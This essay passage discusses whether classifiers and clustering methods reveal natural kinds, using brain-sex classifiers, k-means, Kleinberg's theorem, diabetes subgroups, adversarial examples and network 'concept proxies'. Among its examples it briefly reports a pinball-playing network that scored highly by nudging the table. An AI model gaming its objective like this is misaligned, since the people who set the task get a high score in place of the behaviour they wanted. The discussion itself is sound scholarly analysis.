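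Both positions have problems. Joel's conditions require more consistency than many good biological categories have. Dogs, for example, vary enormously. But a computer's ability to sort brains into two groups is too weak a test of whether there are two kinds of brain. Brains change with age, so a program could probably learn to tell the scans of people over 40 from those of people under 40, even though people don't get a new kind of brain when they turn 40.

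Ward instead uses cluster theories, which hold that members of a kind share properties that regularly occur together, to argue that male and female brains are not natural kinds. In the example of the hundred features, a classifier does well even though the category fails this test. Knowing that someone is on the male side for one feature raises the chance that they are on the male side for another only from 50% to 50.7%, so the features lack the close association that Slater compares to inseparable friends.

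### What a defender could say

Male and female brain types differ from cats and dogs in how much the category lets us predict about its members. Once we know that an animal is a cat, we can predict its teeth, its claws and how it will behave around a mouse. Knowing that a brain belongs to a man gives us much weaker predictions about its other features. The comparison with cats and dogs still gives someone who believes in brain types a good reply to Joel's first condition. If a category doesn't need any feature that all its members share, a lot of overlap between men and women is no objection.

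The defender could also deny that the differences come only from size. *Do Sex and Gender Have Separate Identities?*, a 2024 review, describes a study of 40,028 people by Williams and colleagues, who still found sex differences in brain structure after correcting for brain and body size. This supports the claim that the differences are real, but they could be real without there being two types.

A better defence would be to show that the small differences are related. *Generalizable sex differences in functional brain organization follow the cortical hierarchy* (Luo, Hettwer and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,355 people aged 5 to 23 across four datasets. Males had stronger connections between brain networks, and females had stronger connections within them. The differences followed a single axis from regions for sensing and movement to regions that combine many kinds of information. If one process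 produces this whole pattern, the differences are related.

That would give the defender part of what Boyd asks for, a mechanism behind the cluster. But the pattern is in the averages, which can line up even if most individuals are mixed. The defender would also have to show that a girl who is female-typical at one end of the axis tends to be female-typical at the other. Liu's unrelated scores count against this, though not conclusively, since that study tested adults and measured activity during tasks instead of connections.

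Finally, the defender could appeal to causes. Sex chromosomes and hormones may produce many of the small differences, although Stanford Medicine (2024) noted that Ryali's team took no position on where the differences come from. On Khalidi's view, a kind is a node in a causal network, and many other properties follow from it. This could be a good argument that the sexes are natural kinds of organism, a question Khalidi takes up in *Are Sexes Natural Kinds?*. But then the node is the person's sex, not a type of brain. A cause can have many small effects without those effects forming a kind of their own. Smoking, for example, affects the lungs, skin and teeth, but this doesn't make a "smoker's body" a distinct kind of body.

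### Where the two categories came from

All of these classifiers learned from scans that people had already labelled "male" or "female". The researchers didn't ask the computer how many types of brain there are. They told it that there were two groups and who belonged to each, and it looked for a way to recover the labels from the scans. Ward's broader conclusion is that we shouldn't confuse supervised classification with scientific classification. (She thinks some methods that work without labels might help to find natural kinds, if scientists use them cautiously.)

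If the engineers changed the age-sorting program's boundary from 40 to 45 and relabelled the scans, the program would learn the new boundary, probably about as well as the old one. Its success wouldn't show that either boundary marks a real division. In *Machine learning and essentialism*, Šekrst and Skansi (2022) argue more generally that the supposed essences in supervised learning are in the targets that people wrote, not in the data, so a successful system isn't substantial evidence that essences exist independently of us.

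The labels also determine what counts as a mistake. If a network classifies a woman's scan as male, the researchers record an error. They don't conclude that she has a male brain, although someone who believed that a person's brain type can differ from their sex might. The network's accuracy therefore measures how often its output matches the labels, and it can't show that the people who labelled the scans drew the boundary in the wrong place.

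Even the sharp division into two categories can be something people choose to impose on the output. Many classifiers produce a number, such as a 74% probability that a scan is from a man, and a cut-off at 50% turns it into "male". Lockhart describes a 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues that kept the probabilities and used them to argue that brains lie on a continuum between female and male. Other researchers have used the same type of model to argue for two categories.

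Lockhart also found some circular reasoning in this literature. In 16 of the 53 papers he reviewed, the main aim was to demonstrate a new method, and sex was a convenient test because the researchers thought the right answers were beyond dispute. Other researchers were using the accuracy of such methods as evidence that brains come in two types. A method's success can't show that there are two types if we assumed there were when we tested it.

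Accurate classification does show that the scans contain information about sex, because otherwise the network couldn't predict the sex of people whose scans weren't in its training data. That information might be spread over a hundred weakly related features or come largely from head size.

### What to ask of the classifier

By the representationalist standard, the main test should be how much knowing only that a brain is male improves predictions of features the classifier never used. Researchers should also check whether people who are typical of their sex in one respect tend to be typical in others, and whether the pattern holds in other age groups and among men and women with the same head size. So far, the evidence on consistency within individuals gives little support to the idea of male and female brain types.

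To apply the pragmatist standard, we have to know what the classifier is for. Doctors rarely need a scan to find out a patient's sex, but a hospital might want to find scans filed under the wrong patient. Suppose 50 of its 10,000 scans are in the file of a patient of the opposite sex. A classifier that is right 93% of the time for each sex would flag about 47 of these, along with about 697 correctly filed scans. Only about 6% of the flagged scans would be misfiled, but a clerk would have to check fewer than 750 files instead of 10,000. The concept would be good enough for this job even if male and female brains aren't natural kinds.

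A "male-typical" score might not be good enough for medicine. To use one to choose a treatment, a doctor would need evidence that it predicts how patients respond, beyond what their recorded sex already predicts. Liu and colleagues add that doctors would need different scores for different purposes, because a person's typicality varies so much from one measure to another.

Schools are another example, since Joel and colleagues say their findings bear on the debate about single-sex education. Suppose a teacher thinks that boys have male brains and so need different lessons. The teacher already knows which pupils are boys, so a classifier that identifies sex from brain scans is no help. The teacher needs to infer how a boy learns from his sex. If boys and girls differ by 0.3 standard deviations in whatever matters for the lesson, that inference will be right about 56% of the time.

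## Can clustering algorithms find natural kinds?

Clustering programs group things by similarity and, unlike the brain classifiers, have no labels to recover, so they can produce groups that nobody had in mind. Ward allows that some of these methods might help to find natural kinds if scientists use them with care. But people still make several decisions before a clustering program starts, so a new group may reflect those decisions rather than a kind that was in the world all along. A small example shows how much the groups depend on them.

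### Four people and two habits

One of the most widely used clustering methods is k-means. Someone chooses a number of groups, k, and the program then follows these steps:

1. Pick k points to be the centres of the groups.
2. Put each thing in the group whose centre is nearest.
3. Move each centre to the average position of the things in its group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes group.

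The aim is to make the total squared error as small as possible:

E = Σ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the position of a thing, cᵢ is the centre of its group, and the sum runs over all the things.

Suppose we want to sort four people into two groups by their hours of exercise in the last fortnight and their cups of coffee a day. Ana does neither, so she is at (0, 0). Ben is at (0, 3), Carla at (4, 0) and Dev at (4, 3).

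Suppose the program starts with Ana and Dev as the centres. Ben is 3 away from Ana and 4 away from Dev, so he joins Ana. Carla is 4 away from Ana and 3 away from Dev, so she joins Dev. The centres move to (0, 1.5) and (4, 1.5), and nobody changes group after that. Everyone is 1.5 from their centre, so the total squared error is 4 × 1.5² = 9. The program has separated the people who exercise from the people who don't.

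It could have separated the coffee drinkers from the others instead. The centres would then be (2, 0) and (2, 3), with everyone 2 away from their centre, and the error would be 4 × 2² = 16. So the split by exercise is better.

If we had recorded exercise in hours per week, Carla and Dev would have a 2 instead of a 4, and no other values would change. The split by exercise would still have an error of 9, but the split by coffee would have an error of 4, because everyone would be only 1 away from the centre of their coffee group. The best grouping would therefore change even though everyone's habits stayed the same.

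| Split | Hours per fortnight | Hours per week | Both habits rescaled to equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| By exercise | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| By coffee | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Ana and Dev against Ben and Carla | 25 | 13 | 8 |

The last column shows the results of the usual remedy, which is to rescale each measurement so that its standard deviation is 1. The units then stop mattering, but the two sensible splits tie. Rescaling treats a typical difference in exercise as being as important as a typical difference in coffee. That weighting may be reasonable, but it is still a choice, like the weightings that determined which birds were alike in the ugly duckling example.

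K-means can also miss the best split because of where it starts. If it uses hours per fortnight and starts with Ana and Ben as the centres, Carla joins Ana and Dev joins Ben. The program then stops at the coffee split, with an error of 16, instead of reaching the better one. Engineers deal with this by running the program from many starting points and keeping the result with the lowest error. Comparing errors can't settle the choice of units, because the error itself depends on them.

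Nor can the error tell us how many groups there are. It always falls as we add groups, and it reaches zero when each person has their own. (Category utility, in Fisher's version, counters this by dividing by the number of groups.)

### Three reasonable demands

One might hope for a better method that avoids these arbitrary choices. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method can meet even three modest demands at once. He considers any function f that takes the distances d between some things and returns a way of grouping them. The demands are:

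- **Scale-invariance.** Multiplying all the distances by the same positive number doesn't change the grouping, so f(λd) = f(d).
- **Richness.** For every possible grouping, there are some distances for which f returns it.
- **Consistency.** If we shrink distances within the groups that f returned, and stretch distances between those groups, f returns the same grouping again.

Three villages are enough to show why richness, scale-invariance and consistency conflict. By richness, a clustering function f must put each village in its own group at some set of distances, say 6, 8 and 10 km, and all three in one group at another set, say 3, 4 and 6 km. If we shrink the first map to a tenth of its size, the distances become 0.6, 0.8 and 1 km, and by scale-invariance the villages stay in separate groups. If we then move the villages apart until the distances are 3, 4 and 6 km, we have only stretched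 distances between different groups, so by consistency the villages must still be separate. But f puts villages at those distances together, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any number of villages and any distances, since we can always shrink the first map until its longest distance is shorter than the shortest one on the second.

This proof uses two extreme groupings that hardly anyone would want, but ruling them out doesn't help much. Kleinberg showed that a scale-invariant and consistent function can't return one grouping for some distances and a finer version of it for others.

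We can have any two of the three. A program that joins everything less than 5 apart is rich and consistent, but its answer depends on whether the distances are in miles or kilometres. One that keeps joining the nearest groups until two are left is scale-invariant and consistent, but it could never report that there are three. And one that joins things separated by less than a tenth of the largest distance is scale-invariant and rich, but not consistent. Moving one remote group further away raises the cut-off, and the program may then merge other groups that it had kept apart. (Kleinberg allows any distances here, including ones that no real map could show.)

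In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David think the trouble comes from the way Kleinberg stated consistency. Suppose six hamlets stand 1 km apart along a road, and a program groups the houses by hamlet. We move the hamlets into three pairs, still 1 km apart within each pair but 50 km from the next pair. No two hamlets have come closer, so consistency requires the program to keep returning six groups. Yet three groups now look like a better answer, even though six is no worse an answer than it was before.

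Ackerman and Ben-David propose scoring groupings instead of picking a single one. A quality measure takes a grouping and the distances and returns a number. The score should stay the same when we multiply all the distances by the same number. It shouldn't get worse when we tighten the groups and move them apart. And for every grouping except the two extreme ones, there should be some distances at which it scores best. Ackerman and Ben-David prove that these demands are compatible by finding measures that meet all of them. They add a fourth demand, that the score must depend only on the distances and not on which particular things are in a group.

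One of their measures is relative margin. To compute it, we choose one member of each group to represent it. For every other member, we divide the distance to the nearest representative by the distance to the second nearest, then average these ratios. The relative margin is the lowest average that any choice of representatives gives, and lower is better.

Suppose exercise is measured in hours per fortnight, and Ana and Carla represent the two exercise groups. Ben is 3 from Ana and 5 from Carla, so his ratio is 0.6, and Dev's is the same. No other choice of representatives gives a lower score, so the split by exercise scores 0.60, while the split by coffee scores 0.75. With exercise in hours per week, the split by exercise scores 0.67 and the split by coffee scores 0.55, so the split by coffee is now better.

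Even a good measure of clustering quality can therefore give a different result when someone changes the unit of one measurement, because scale-invariance only protects against stretching all the distances equally. Ackerman and Ben-David's reply does show that Kleinberg's theorem doesn't make the idea of a good clustering incoherent. But several different measures pass their test, and these can disagree. For example, relative margin gives better scores to compact groups, while weakest link can give a good score to a long, straggling group if its members form a chain without wide gaps.

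### How much credit does the program deserve?

The philosopher David Watson claimed in 2023 that we learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms "or something very much like them". *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* (Mollema, 2024) sets out Watson's argument and the exchange that followed. Watson thinks human minds divide the world in much the way these algorithms do, and that it makes no difference whether a brain or a computer does the dividing. He thinks there may be kinds that no algorithm could compute, so he doesn't equate natural kinds with whatever an ideal clustering algorithm would find. He also takes a pragmatic view of kinds, on which a coarse grouping and a finer one can each be the right answer to a different question.

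Tom Sterkenburg objected that this gives the program too much credit. Before it can start, someone has to specify how to measure the distance between things. If they choose well, the program may return natural kinds, but otherwise it won't. Afterwards, someone has to test whether the groups support predictions about anything else. Sterkenburg thinks that finding natural kinds depends mainly on these two steps, and that nobody has explained why the clustering step itself would be good at it. We can judge a program that learns from labels by how often it gets them right, but clustering programs have no such standard, and he takes Kleinberg's theorem to show that no ideal one exists.

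Watson (2023), in *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary*, answered both points. He agreed that it would be absurd to say that all clustering algorithms find natural kinds, because many of them produce bizarre groups. But he argued that the choice of distance is part of the algorithm. Engineers who train a program on labels also have to choose how to score its errors, and if we count every such choice as external, hardly any algorithm will be left. He added that clustering does have standards of success. We can check whether the groups stay stable when we repeat the analysis on random samples of the data, and whether they generalise to new cases. According to HLRS's *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short comment from a supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, he said he had only meant that clustering is "an essential component of any effort to identify natural kinds".

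I think Watson can count the choice of distance as part of the algorithm, but that doesn't answer the objection. In the example of the four people, the program did the same arithmetic both times, and it found the exercisers in one case and the coffee drinkers in the other because of what we gave it. A person made that choice, whatever we call it, and if one of the two groupings were a natural kind, the arithmetic wouldn't explain why we had found it.

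Stability also doesn't show that clusters are natural kinds. Suppose a thousand people have heights spread evenly between 150 and 190 cm. K-means with two groups will split them at about 170 cm, reducing the total squared error by three quarters. If we repeat the analysis on another thousand people from the same population, the split will nearly always fall within a centimetre of 170 again. The groups are stable and they generalise, but they aren't two kinds of people. The program divided a continuous range of heights in two because we asked for two groups.

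Watson's restated claim has a different problem. Chemists discovered that jade is two minerals by analysing its composition, without running anything like k-means. One could count comparing chemical analyses as grouping by similarity, but then "something very much like" clustering covers nearly anything an investigator might do, and we learn little about clustering programs from the claim.

Mollema takes a position between the two. He thinks Sterkenburg's criticism is too severe, because a theorem about ideal clustering functions can't settle whether a grouping is a natural kind. That question requires observation and experiment, and an imperfect method may still help scientists get closer to the right groups. This seems correct. Nobody can look at six measurements of nine thousand patients and see which patients resemble each other, so a program that suggests groups gives people something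 to test.

But Mollema also thinks that Watson conflates everyday sorting with scientific sorting. His example is the everyday concept of water, which, as Malt's study suggested, doesn't simply track H2O. If the mind does work like a clustering program, its groups reflect human experience and needs, and there is no reason to expect them to match the kinds that scientists look for. So Mollema would drop "natural" from Watson's claim and say only that we identify kinds in this way. The HLRS comment goes a little further, claiming that clustering algorithms construct clusters and that somebody else has to establish that a cluster is a natural kind. Watson himself accepts the need for outside evidence. If a program divides cancer patients into subtypes, for instance, he would have researchers test whether survival times differ between the subtypes.

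### Ask what the clusters are for

Hennig (2018), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that a data set has no single right clustering, because people cluster data for different purposes, which call for different groups.

Hennig argues that the right grouping depends on what we want it for. One of his examples is a ball of points with a ring of points around it, which we can picture as a village on an island in a round lake, with houses all along the shore. Textbooks often use such data to show that k-means fails. With two groups, k-means always separates them by a straight line, so it cuts the shore in half, while most people would say that the two groups are obviously the island and the shore. Someone planning a ferry timetable does need to separate the island from the shore. But k-means would work better for someone who has to place two radio masts so that every house is fairly close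 to one. Houses on opposite shores are further from each other than from the island, so it isn't obvious that they belong together.

Hennig distinguishes realist aims from constructive ones. A biologist who wants to know which plants belong to one species has a realist aim, because she thinks there is a fact that her measurements may reveal. A shop that divides its customers into six segments so it can write an advertisement for each has a constructive aim, and the segments don't need to have gaps between them. He accepts that the distinction isn't sharp. Social classes could be real divisions of a society or just a convenient way to describe its inequality. Even the biologist has to decide what counts as a species before she can choose a method. Members of a species may live far apart and vary in size, so a method like k-means, which penalises large differences within a group, would probably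 suit her badly.

He lists thirteen things people may want from a clustering, some of which conflict. We might want the members of a group to be similar to each other, but also want a group to include everything that a chain of near neighbours connects, and in the case of the lake we can't have both. We might want groups that come out the same in every sample, but this is often easier to get with a few broad groups than with many uniform ones. He advises deciding which of these features matter for the purpose and then picking a method that delivers them.

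Hennig still thinks clusterings can be tested against reality. He follows Hasok Chang in taking reality to be whatever resists our will, and he describes several tests. Researchers can repeat the clustering on new samples, add random noise, or try a different method and see whether the same groups appear. They can generate artificial data from known groups to check whether the method recovers groups of that shape. They can also compare the clusters with information that wasn't used to form them. If researchers change their aims after seeing the first results, as Hennig says his clients often do, they should confirm the new groups on fresh data.

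Comparing clusters with known categories requires more care than people usually take. Researchers often test a clustering method on data with supposedly known categories, such as measurements of 150 irises from three species, and count how many plants the method puts in the right group. Hennig points out that a real category may not show up as a cluster. Men and women may give much the same answers to an attitude survey, and a method that failed to separate them wouldn't be making a mistake. For the same reason, a method that recovers one set of categories won't necessarily find the groups we want in different data.

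### Five kinds of diabetes

Doctors usually divide diabetes into two main types. In type 1, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Type 2 covers most other cases, and patients with it vary widely. In *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes*, Ahlqvist, Storm and colleagues (2018) used clustering to look for a better classification, one that would help doctors tailor treatment and identify at diagnosis the patients at high risk of complications.

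Researchers used k-means and another clustering method to group 8,980 people newly diagnosed with diabetes in southern Sweden. They clustered the patients on six measurements: age at diagnosis, body mass index, average blood sugar over recent months, how well the insulin-producing cells were working, whether the blood contained an antibody that indicates an immune attack on those cells, and how strongly the body resisted insulin.

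The analysis produced five groups. According to the NHS summary of the study, 577 patients (6.4%) were in a group with severe autoimmune diabetes. They had the antibody, were fairly young and slim, and made little insulin. Another 1,575 (17.5%) had severe insulin-deficient diabetes, and resembled the first group but lacked the antibody. The remaining 76% were in three groups, which the researchers named severe insulin-resistant, mild obesity-related and mild age-related diabetes.

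The first two groups illustrate Sterkenburg's point well. Only the antibody clearly separates them, and the researchers measured it because doctors already knew it was a sign of autoimmune disease. If they had left it out, the program would have had little basis for putting these patients in different groups.

The clusters did pass some of Hennig's checks. Ahlqvist and colleagues found similar groups in other Swedish and Finnish patients, and FORRT's atlas of replications lists one later successful repeat of the study. The groups also differed in ways the program had no data on. Patients in the insulin-resistant group were more likely than those in the two mild groups to develop kidney disease, and patients in the insulin-deficient group had the highest risk of eye damage. These differences matter more than the repeated groupings, because the program could have found the same groups again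 just by cutting a continuous range in the same places, as with the thousand people of evenly spread heights.

Yet even a cut through a continuous range can predict outcomes. Suppose the risk of some complication rises steadily with age, from 2% at 40 to 10% at 80. If patients are spread evenly over these ages and a program splits them at 60, the average risk is 4% in the younger group and 8% in the older one, so a patient's group helps predict the risk. But a doctor who goes by the groups will tell a patient of 59 that her risk is 4% and a patient of 61 that his is 8%, when the true figures are 5.8% and 6.2%. The doctor would do better to use each patient's age.

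The same thing seems to happen with the diabetes clusters. Researchers who reproduced them in data from a drug trial found that the disease did progress differently in different clusters. But age at diagnosis alone explained about as much of the difference in how fast patients' blood sugar control got worse. Kidney function measured at the start of the trial predicted who would develop kidney disease better than the clusters did. A few simple facts, such as sex, age and body mass index, were also more useful than the patient's cluster for choosing a drug.

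This result counts seriously against the view that the clusters are natural kinds. A patient's cluster is calculated from six measurements, so it can't add any information to them. But if the clusters were kinds of disease with different causes, we would expect them to be a good way of using that information. Telling a vet that an animal is a cat is more useful than giving her its weight and tail length, but telling a doctor that a patient has mild age-related diabetes seems less useful than giving her the patient's age and a few other measurements.

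The five groups don't meet the representationalist standard equally well. The autoimmune group has the best claim to be a natural kind. Its members share a mechanism, an attack by the immune system, that explains why they make little insulin, so the group passes Boyd's test. But doctors knew about this mechanism before anyone ran the program. Insulin deficiency and insulin resistance are also real causal processes, and much else about a patient follows from them, as Khalidi requires of a kind. But a patient can have some of each, so the two processes might produce a continuous range of patients instead of separate groups. The case for separate kinds would require gaps between the groups, or a cause that is present in one group and absent in the next. The evidence so far is weaker for the two mild groups than for the others, since their names describe little more than the patients' weight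 and age.

A pragmatist will judge the clusters by the aims that Ahlqvist and colleagues set themselves. The clusters help predict the risk of complications, but a doctor who has the six measurements needed to assign a patient to a cluster can usually predict that risk at least as well without it. The clusters were also meant to help tailor treatment, but a commentator in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Diabetes should be grouped into five types, rather than two* said that practice wouldn't change until there was evidence that treating them differently affects patients' outcomes. A trial could provide that evidence by having some doctors choose drugs by cluster and others choose them directly from the patient's measurements. The clusters might still be good enough for a less demanding use, such as deciding which of five leaflets to give a patient when a clinic can't afford to print one for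 every combination of age, weight and insulin level.

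## What if a feature predicts well but people cannot understand it?

The program that grouped the diabetes patients used six measurements that any doctor could explain. A network that takes in raw images finds its own features, and people often don't know what they are. One danger is that the network has found a trick, as a German horse named Hans did in the early 1900s. Hans seemed to do sums, tapping out the answers with his hoof, but he was reacting to small signals that people gave without meaning to, so he needed someone in view who knew the answer.

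Engineers call it a Clever Hans problem when a learned system succeeds through an accidental cue like this. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes a network that played a video-game version of pinball better than people do. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues traced which parts of the screen affected its moves and found that the flippers did not. The network got the ball close to a high-scoring switch, then kept nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would have ended the turn after a few hard shoves.

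Nudging works for someone who only wants a high score in the video game, but not for someone who wants to play on a real table. Particle physicists have a similar problem when they train a network on simulated collisions to look for a new particle. Each simulation has to assume a mass for the particle, and the network may learn to recognise that mass and then miss the real particle if its mass is different. Once physicists know the network may do this, they can penalise it during training for relying on the mass.

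These cases are fairly easy to judge because somebody identified the cue and could say where it would stop working. A cue that keeps working is harder to judge when nobody can say what it is.

### Training on the wrong labels

In a well-known demonstration, researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. People couldn't see any difference, but a network that had recognised the panda now called it a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. Engineers call such an image an adversarial example. Images made to fool one network often fooled others too, as Buckner recounts, even ones with a different design and different training data. The networks often gave the same wrong label as well. That agreement is hard to explain if the mistakes came from noise, as many first thought, because noise here means accidental quirks that a network memorised from its own training pictures.

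In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Suppose a network has to tell dogs from cats. Let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let f(x) be a number that the network computes from a picture x. The feature f is useful if it tends to go with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

Here E is the average over all pictures. The feature is robustly useful if this still holds when an opponent makes the most damaging small change δ to every picture:

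E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose dogs and cats differ in the same way as men's and women's brains, with dogs 0.3 standard deviations higher on each of 100 measurements, so that the total again identifies 93% of the animals. An opponent then lowers every measurement by 0.3 standard deviations for each dog and raises it by the same amount for each cat. Each change is small, but together they swap the average totals of dogs and cats. The table compares this classifier with one that uses a single measurement on which dogs and cats differ by 3 standard deviations.

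| Change to each measurement | Accuracy with one large difference | Accuracy with 100 small differences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 93% |
| 0.15 | 91% | 50% |
| 0.30 | 88% | 7% |

Both features are equally useful, but only the large difference is robustly useful against changes of this size.

To find out whether real networks rely on useful features that aren't robust, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The experiment went as follows:

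1. Train a network on the photographs with their normal labels.
2. Alter each training photograph slightly, so that the network puts it in the next class on the list. It now takes a cat for a deer, for example, and a dog for a frog.
3. Give each altered photograph the label of that next class.
4. Train a new network on the altered photographs with their new labels, and test it on ordinary photographs with ordinary labels.

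Each photograph consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and the alteration, if spread evenly, changes each number by less than 1% of its range. To a person, the new training set would look like photographs with the wrong labels. Someone who learned from it would call cats "deer" and get nearly every test photograph wrong. But the new network got 43.7% of them right, compared with 10% for guessing. Only the alteration connected the picture of a cat with the label "deer", so the alteration must have contained something that also occurs in ordinary pictures of deer.

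Buckner also reports that when the researchers in the same work removed the non-robust features from the training pictures, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. So some of the networks' accuracy had come from features that people don't notice.

This is good evidence that the features predict the labels of new photographs, but a feature can pass this test and still be a Clever Hans cue, because those photographs came from the same collection as the training set. If most of the deer had been in pictures from one type of camera, a faint trace of that camera would have helped on the test photographs too, but it would have been useless on anyone else's pictures of deer.

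### Attacks that carry no information

Some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made some by changing the second step of the experiment. The usual method alters a picture in whatever direction makes the network more confident of the wrong label. To get a picture of a dog labelled "plane", for example, it may make the picture bluer, and blue is a genuine clue because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran instead altered each picture to fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starting points, still labelled it correctly. This was meant to remove any clue the networks shared.

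He then repeated the experiment with both kinds of picture. These are his results for one way of measuring the size of the alteration (he allowed larger changes than the ones behind the 43.7%):

| | Usual method | Nakkiran's method |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that fool the original network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Pictures that also fool a freshly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| New network trained on the pictures: correct on ordinary photographs | 33.2% | 2.8% |
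| The same network: gives the next class on the list instead | 27.3% | 70.8% |

His pictures fooled the original network about as often, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes. It mostly learned to call cats "deer", as a person would have.

Nakkiran also built a case with no subtle clues to find. Each picture was all black or all white, with a little random noise in the pixels, and he gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier can separate black from white even if someone changes every pixel by nearly half its range. He trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures. After one pass through the data, it was still robust. Once it had fitted even the wrong labels, changing each pixel by half a percent of its range was enough to flip almost all its answers. The weakness came from memorising the wrong labels, which is roughly what people had first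 suspected.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. They also thought Nakkiran's results supported their view. His pictures didn't fool other networks or teach a new network anything useful, as we would expect if useful features are why other adversarial pictures do both. Their reply seems fair, and Nakkiran agrees that some adversarial examples come from useful features and others don't. So we can't tell whether a network was using a real pattern just from the fact that a picture fooled it.

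He also thinks that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because for any robust feature we can define a non-robust one that agrees with it on every picture that actually occurs and differs only on slightly altered ones. Goodman made "grue" out of "green" in the same way. Since we can always define such a feature, we learn nothing about dogs or deer from its existence. We have to find out which features networks really learn, and the relabelling experiment at least does that.

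### Lens flare

Buckner thinks these results reopen Goodman's riddle. Quine trusted our evolved sense of similarity as a starting point, but he expected mature sciences to replace it with whatever groupings worked best. A network starts from a different standard of similarity. If its features allow better predictions, someone who accepts Quine's defence of "green" for pragmatic reasons should be willing to use them too.

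Buckner's example is protein folding. When the AlphaFold system first entered a competition to predict the shapes of proteins, it beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that networks do well at this because they detect complicated patterns, spread over the whole protein, that people can't grasp. If so, the ability that makes networks easy to fool with pictures might also make them good at biology.

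A feature can be useful for prediction without being part of the thing we are studying. A photograph taken towards the sun may contain a row of bright discs, called lens flare. We can use the discs to estimate where the sun was and roughly how bright it was, so they aren't random noise, but they aren't objects in the sky either, and their shape depends a good deal on the lens. Buckner calls such a pattern an artefact, and he thinks people who argue about whether networks detect signal or noise have overlooked this possibility.

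His mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often represent a signal as a sum of smooth waves. Suppose a signal jumps suddenly from −1 to 1 and back again at regular intervals. The sum of the first N waves is

S(x) = (4/π) × [sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + … + (sin (2N − 1)x)/(2N − 1)]

Just after the jump, this sum overshoots 1 before settling near it. Its peak is 1.20 with two waves and about 1.18 with either ten or a thousand. Adding waves brings the peak closer to the jump but hardly lowers it. The peak is therefore an excellent guide to where the signal jumps, but its height overstates the signal's strength by about 18%.

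A pattern can be real even if people can't perceive it. Many birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell in their eyes and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Those contrasts may explain why a female chooses one male over another, and an ornithologist would be wrong to call them artefacts just because she couldn't see them.

Buckner suggests three ways to tell the difference. We can look for the cause of a pattern, as engineers did when networks that generate images kept producing faint checkerboards. They traced these to the size of the steps in which the network built up the picture, and changing the method reduced them. We can also see whether quite different methods find the same pattern. If we photograph a street with another lens, the flare will change and the street lamps will stay where they are. This doesn't help much if the methods share a flaw, since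 two cameras with similar lenses will produce similar flare. (The same worry arises when separately trained networks turn out to share features.)

Buckner's last suggestion is to intervene on the feature and see whether the thing it predicts changes. Sunlight flickering through the trees on one of his favourite cycle rides used to give him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. The aura predicted perfectly that he was in that forest, but taking medicine to stop it wouldn't have changed the forest. If scientists could use one of the network's protein patterns to make a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was real.

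A successful intervention is better evidence than a failed one. Dyeing a man's grey hair doesn't make him younger, but the grey hair was a real feature of him and a fair guide to his age. Changing the instrument may be a better way to expose an artefact. If the pattern disappears when we change the lens, or the steps in which a network builds a picture, while everything in front of the camera stays the same, we have good reason to think the instrument produced it.

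Buckner adds that whether something counts as an artefact can depend on what we want. The director J. J. Abrams filled his first *Star Trek* film with lens flares because he wanted the future to look bright. Our purposes may determine whether we should remove a flare, but they don't change what caused it, so a viewer who took one for a weapon being fired would still have been mistaken.

### Does a network have concepts or only proxies?

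Boge is more worried than Buckner about useful features that people can't understand. He argues that networks have what he calls functional concept proxies rather than concepts. Something is a functional concept proxy for a given set of tasks if it plays the causal role a concept would play in those tasks, but fails to play that role in some other task. This definition is deliberately broad, and he thinks even an automatic door presumably has a proxy for "person". The door has one only because its designers put it there, whereas deep networks can develop proxies on their own.

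His simplest scientific example is SciNet, a network that Raban Iten and colleagues trained on the simulated motion of a pendulum. The motion follows the equation

m·a = −k·x − b·v

where m is the mass, x the position, v the speed and a the acceleration. The constant k measures how strongly the pendulum pulls back towards the middle, and b measures how quickly friction slows it. For a given start, k and b (each divided by the mass) fix the whole motion. SciNet saw only past positions and had to predict later ones, using three units to summarise what it had seen. After training, one unit's activity matched the friction constant, another's matched the pull-back constant, and the third was barely active. Nobody had told the network about either constant.

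In another of Boge's examples, Chang and colleagues trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. They then reweighted the collisions so that the network could no longer use the particle's mass to detect it, and in one version of the simulation the network did no better than guessing. It had evidently been relying on information about mass, although they hadn't supplied the mass as an input. But according to Boge, the network didn't have the concept of mass, because it had no concept of particles, collisions or decay to connect it with.

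Boge also argues from networks' mistakes. David Bau and colleagues found that, in a network that generated pictures, switching off certain units removed the trees. Other units added greyish-violet smudges to pictures of bedrooms. Boge doubts that a system that treats smudges as a normal part of a bedroom has any concept of a bed, and thinks it has learned only which pixels tend to occur together. As for the panda, he compares the network to a police officer who fails to recognise a wanted man because the man has put on a little make-up, and we wouldn't say that the officer had an unusual but respectable concept of that man.

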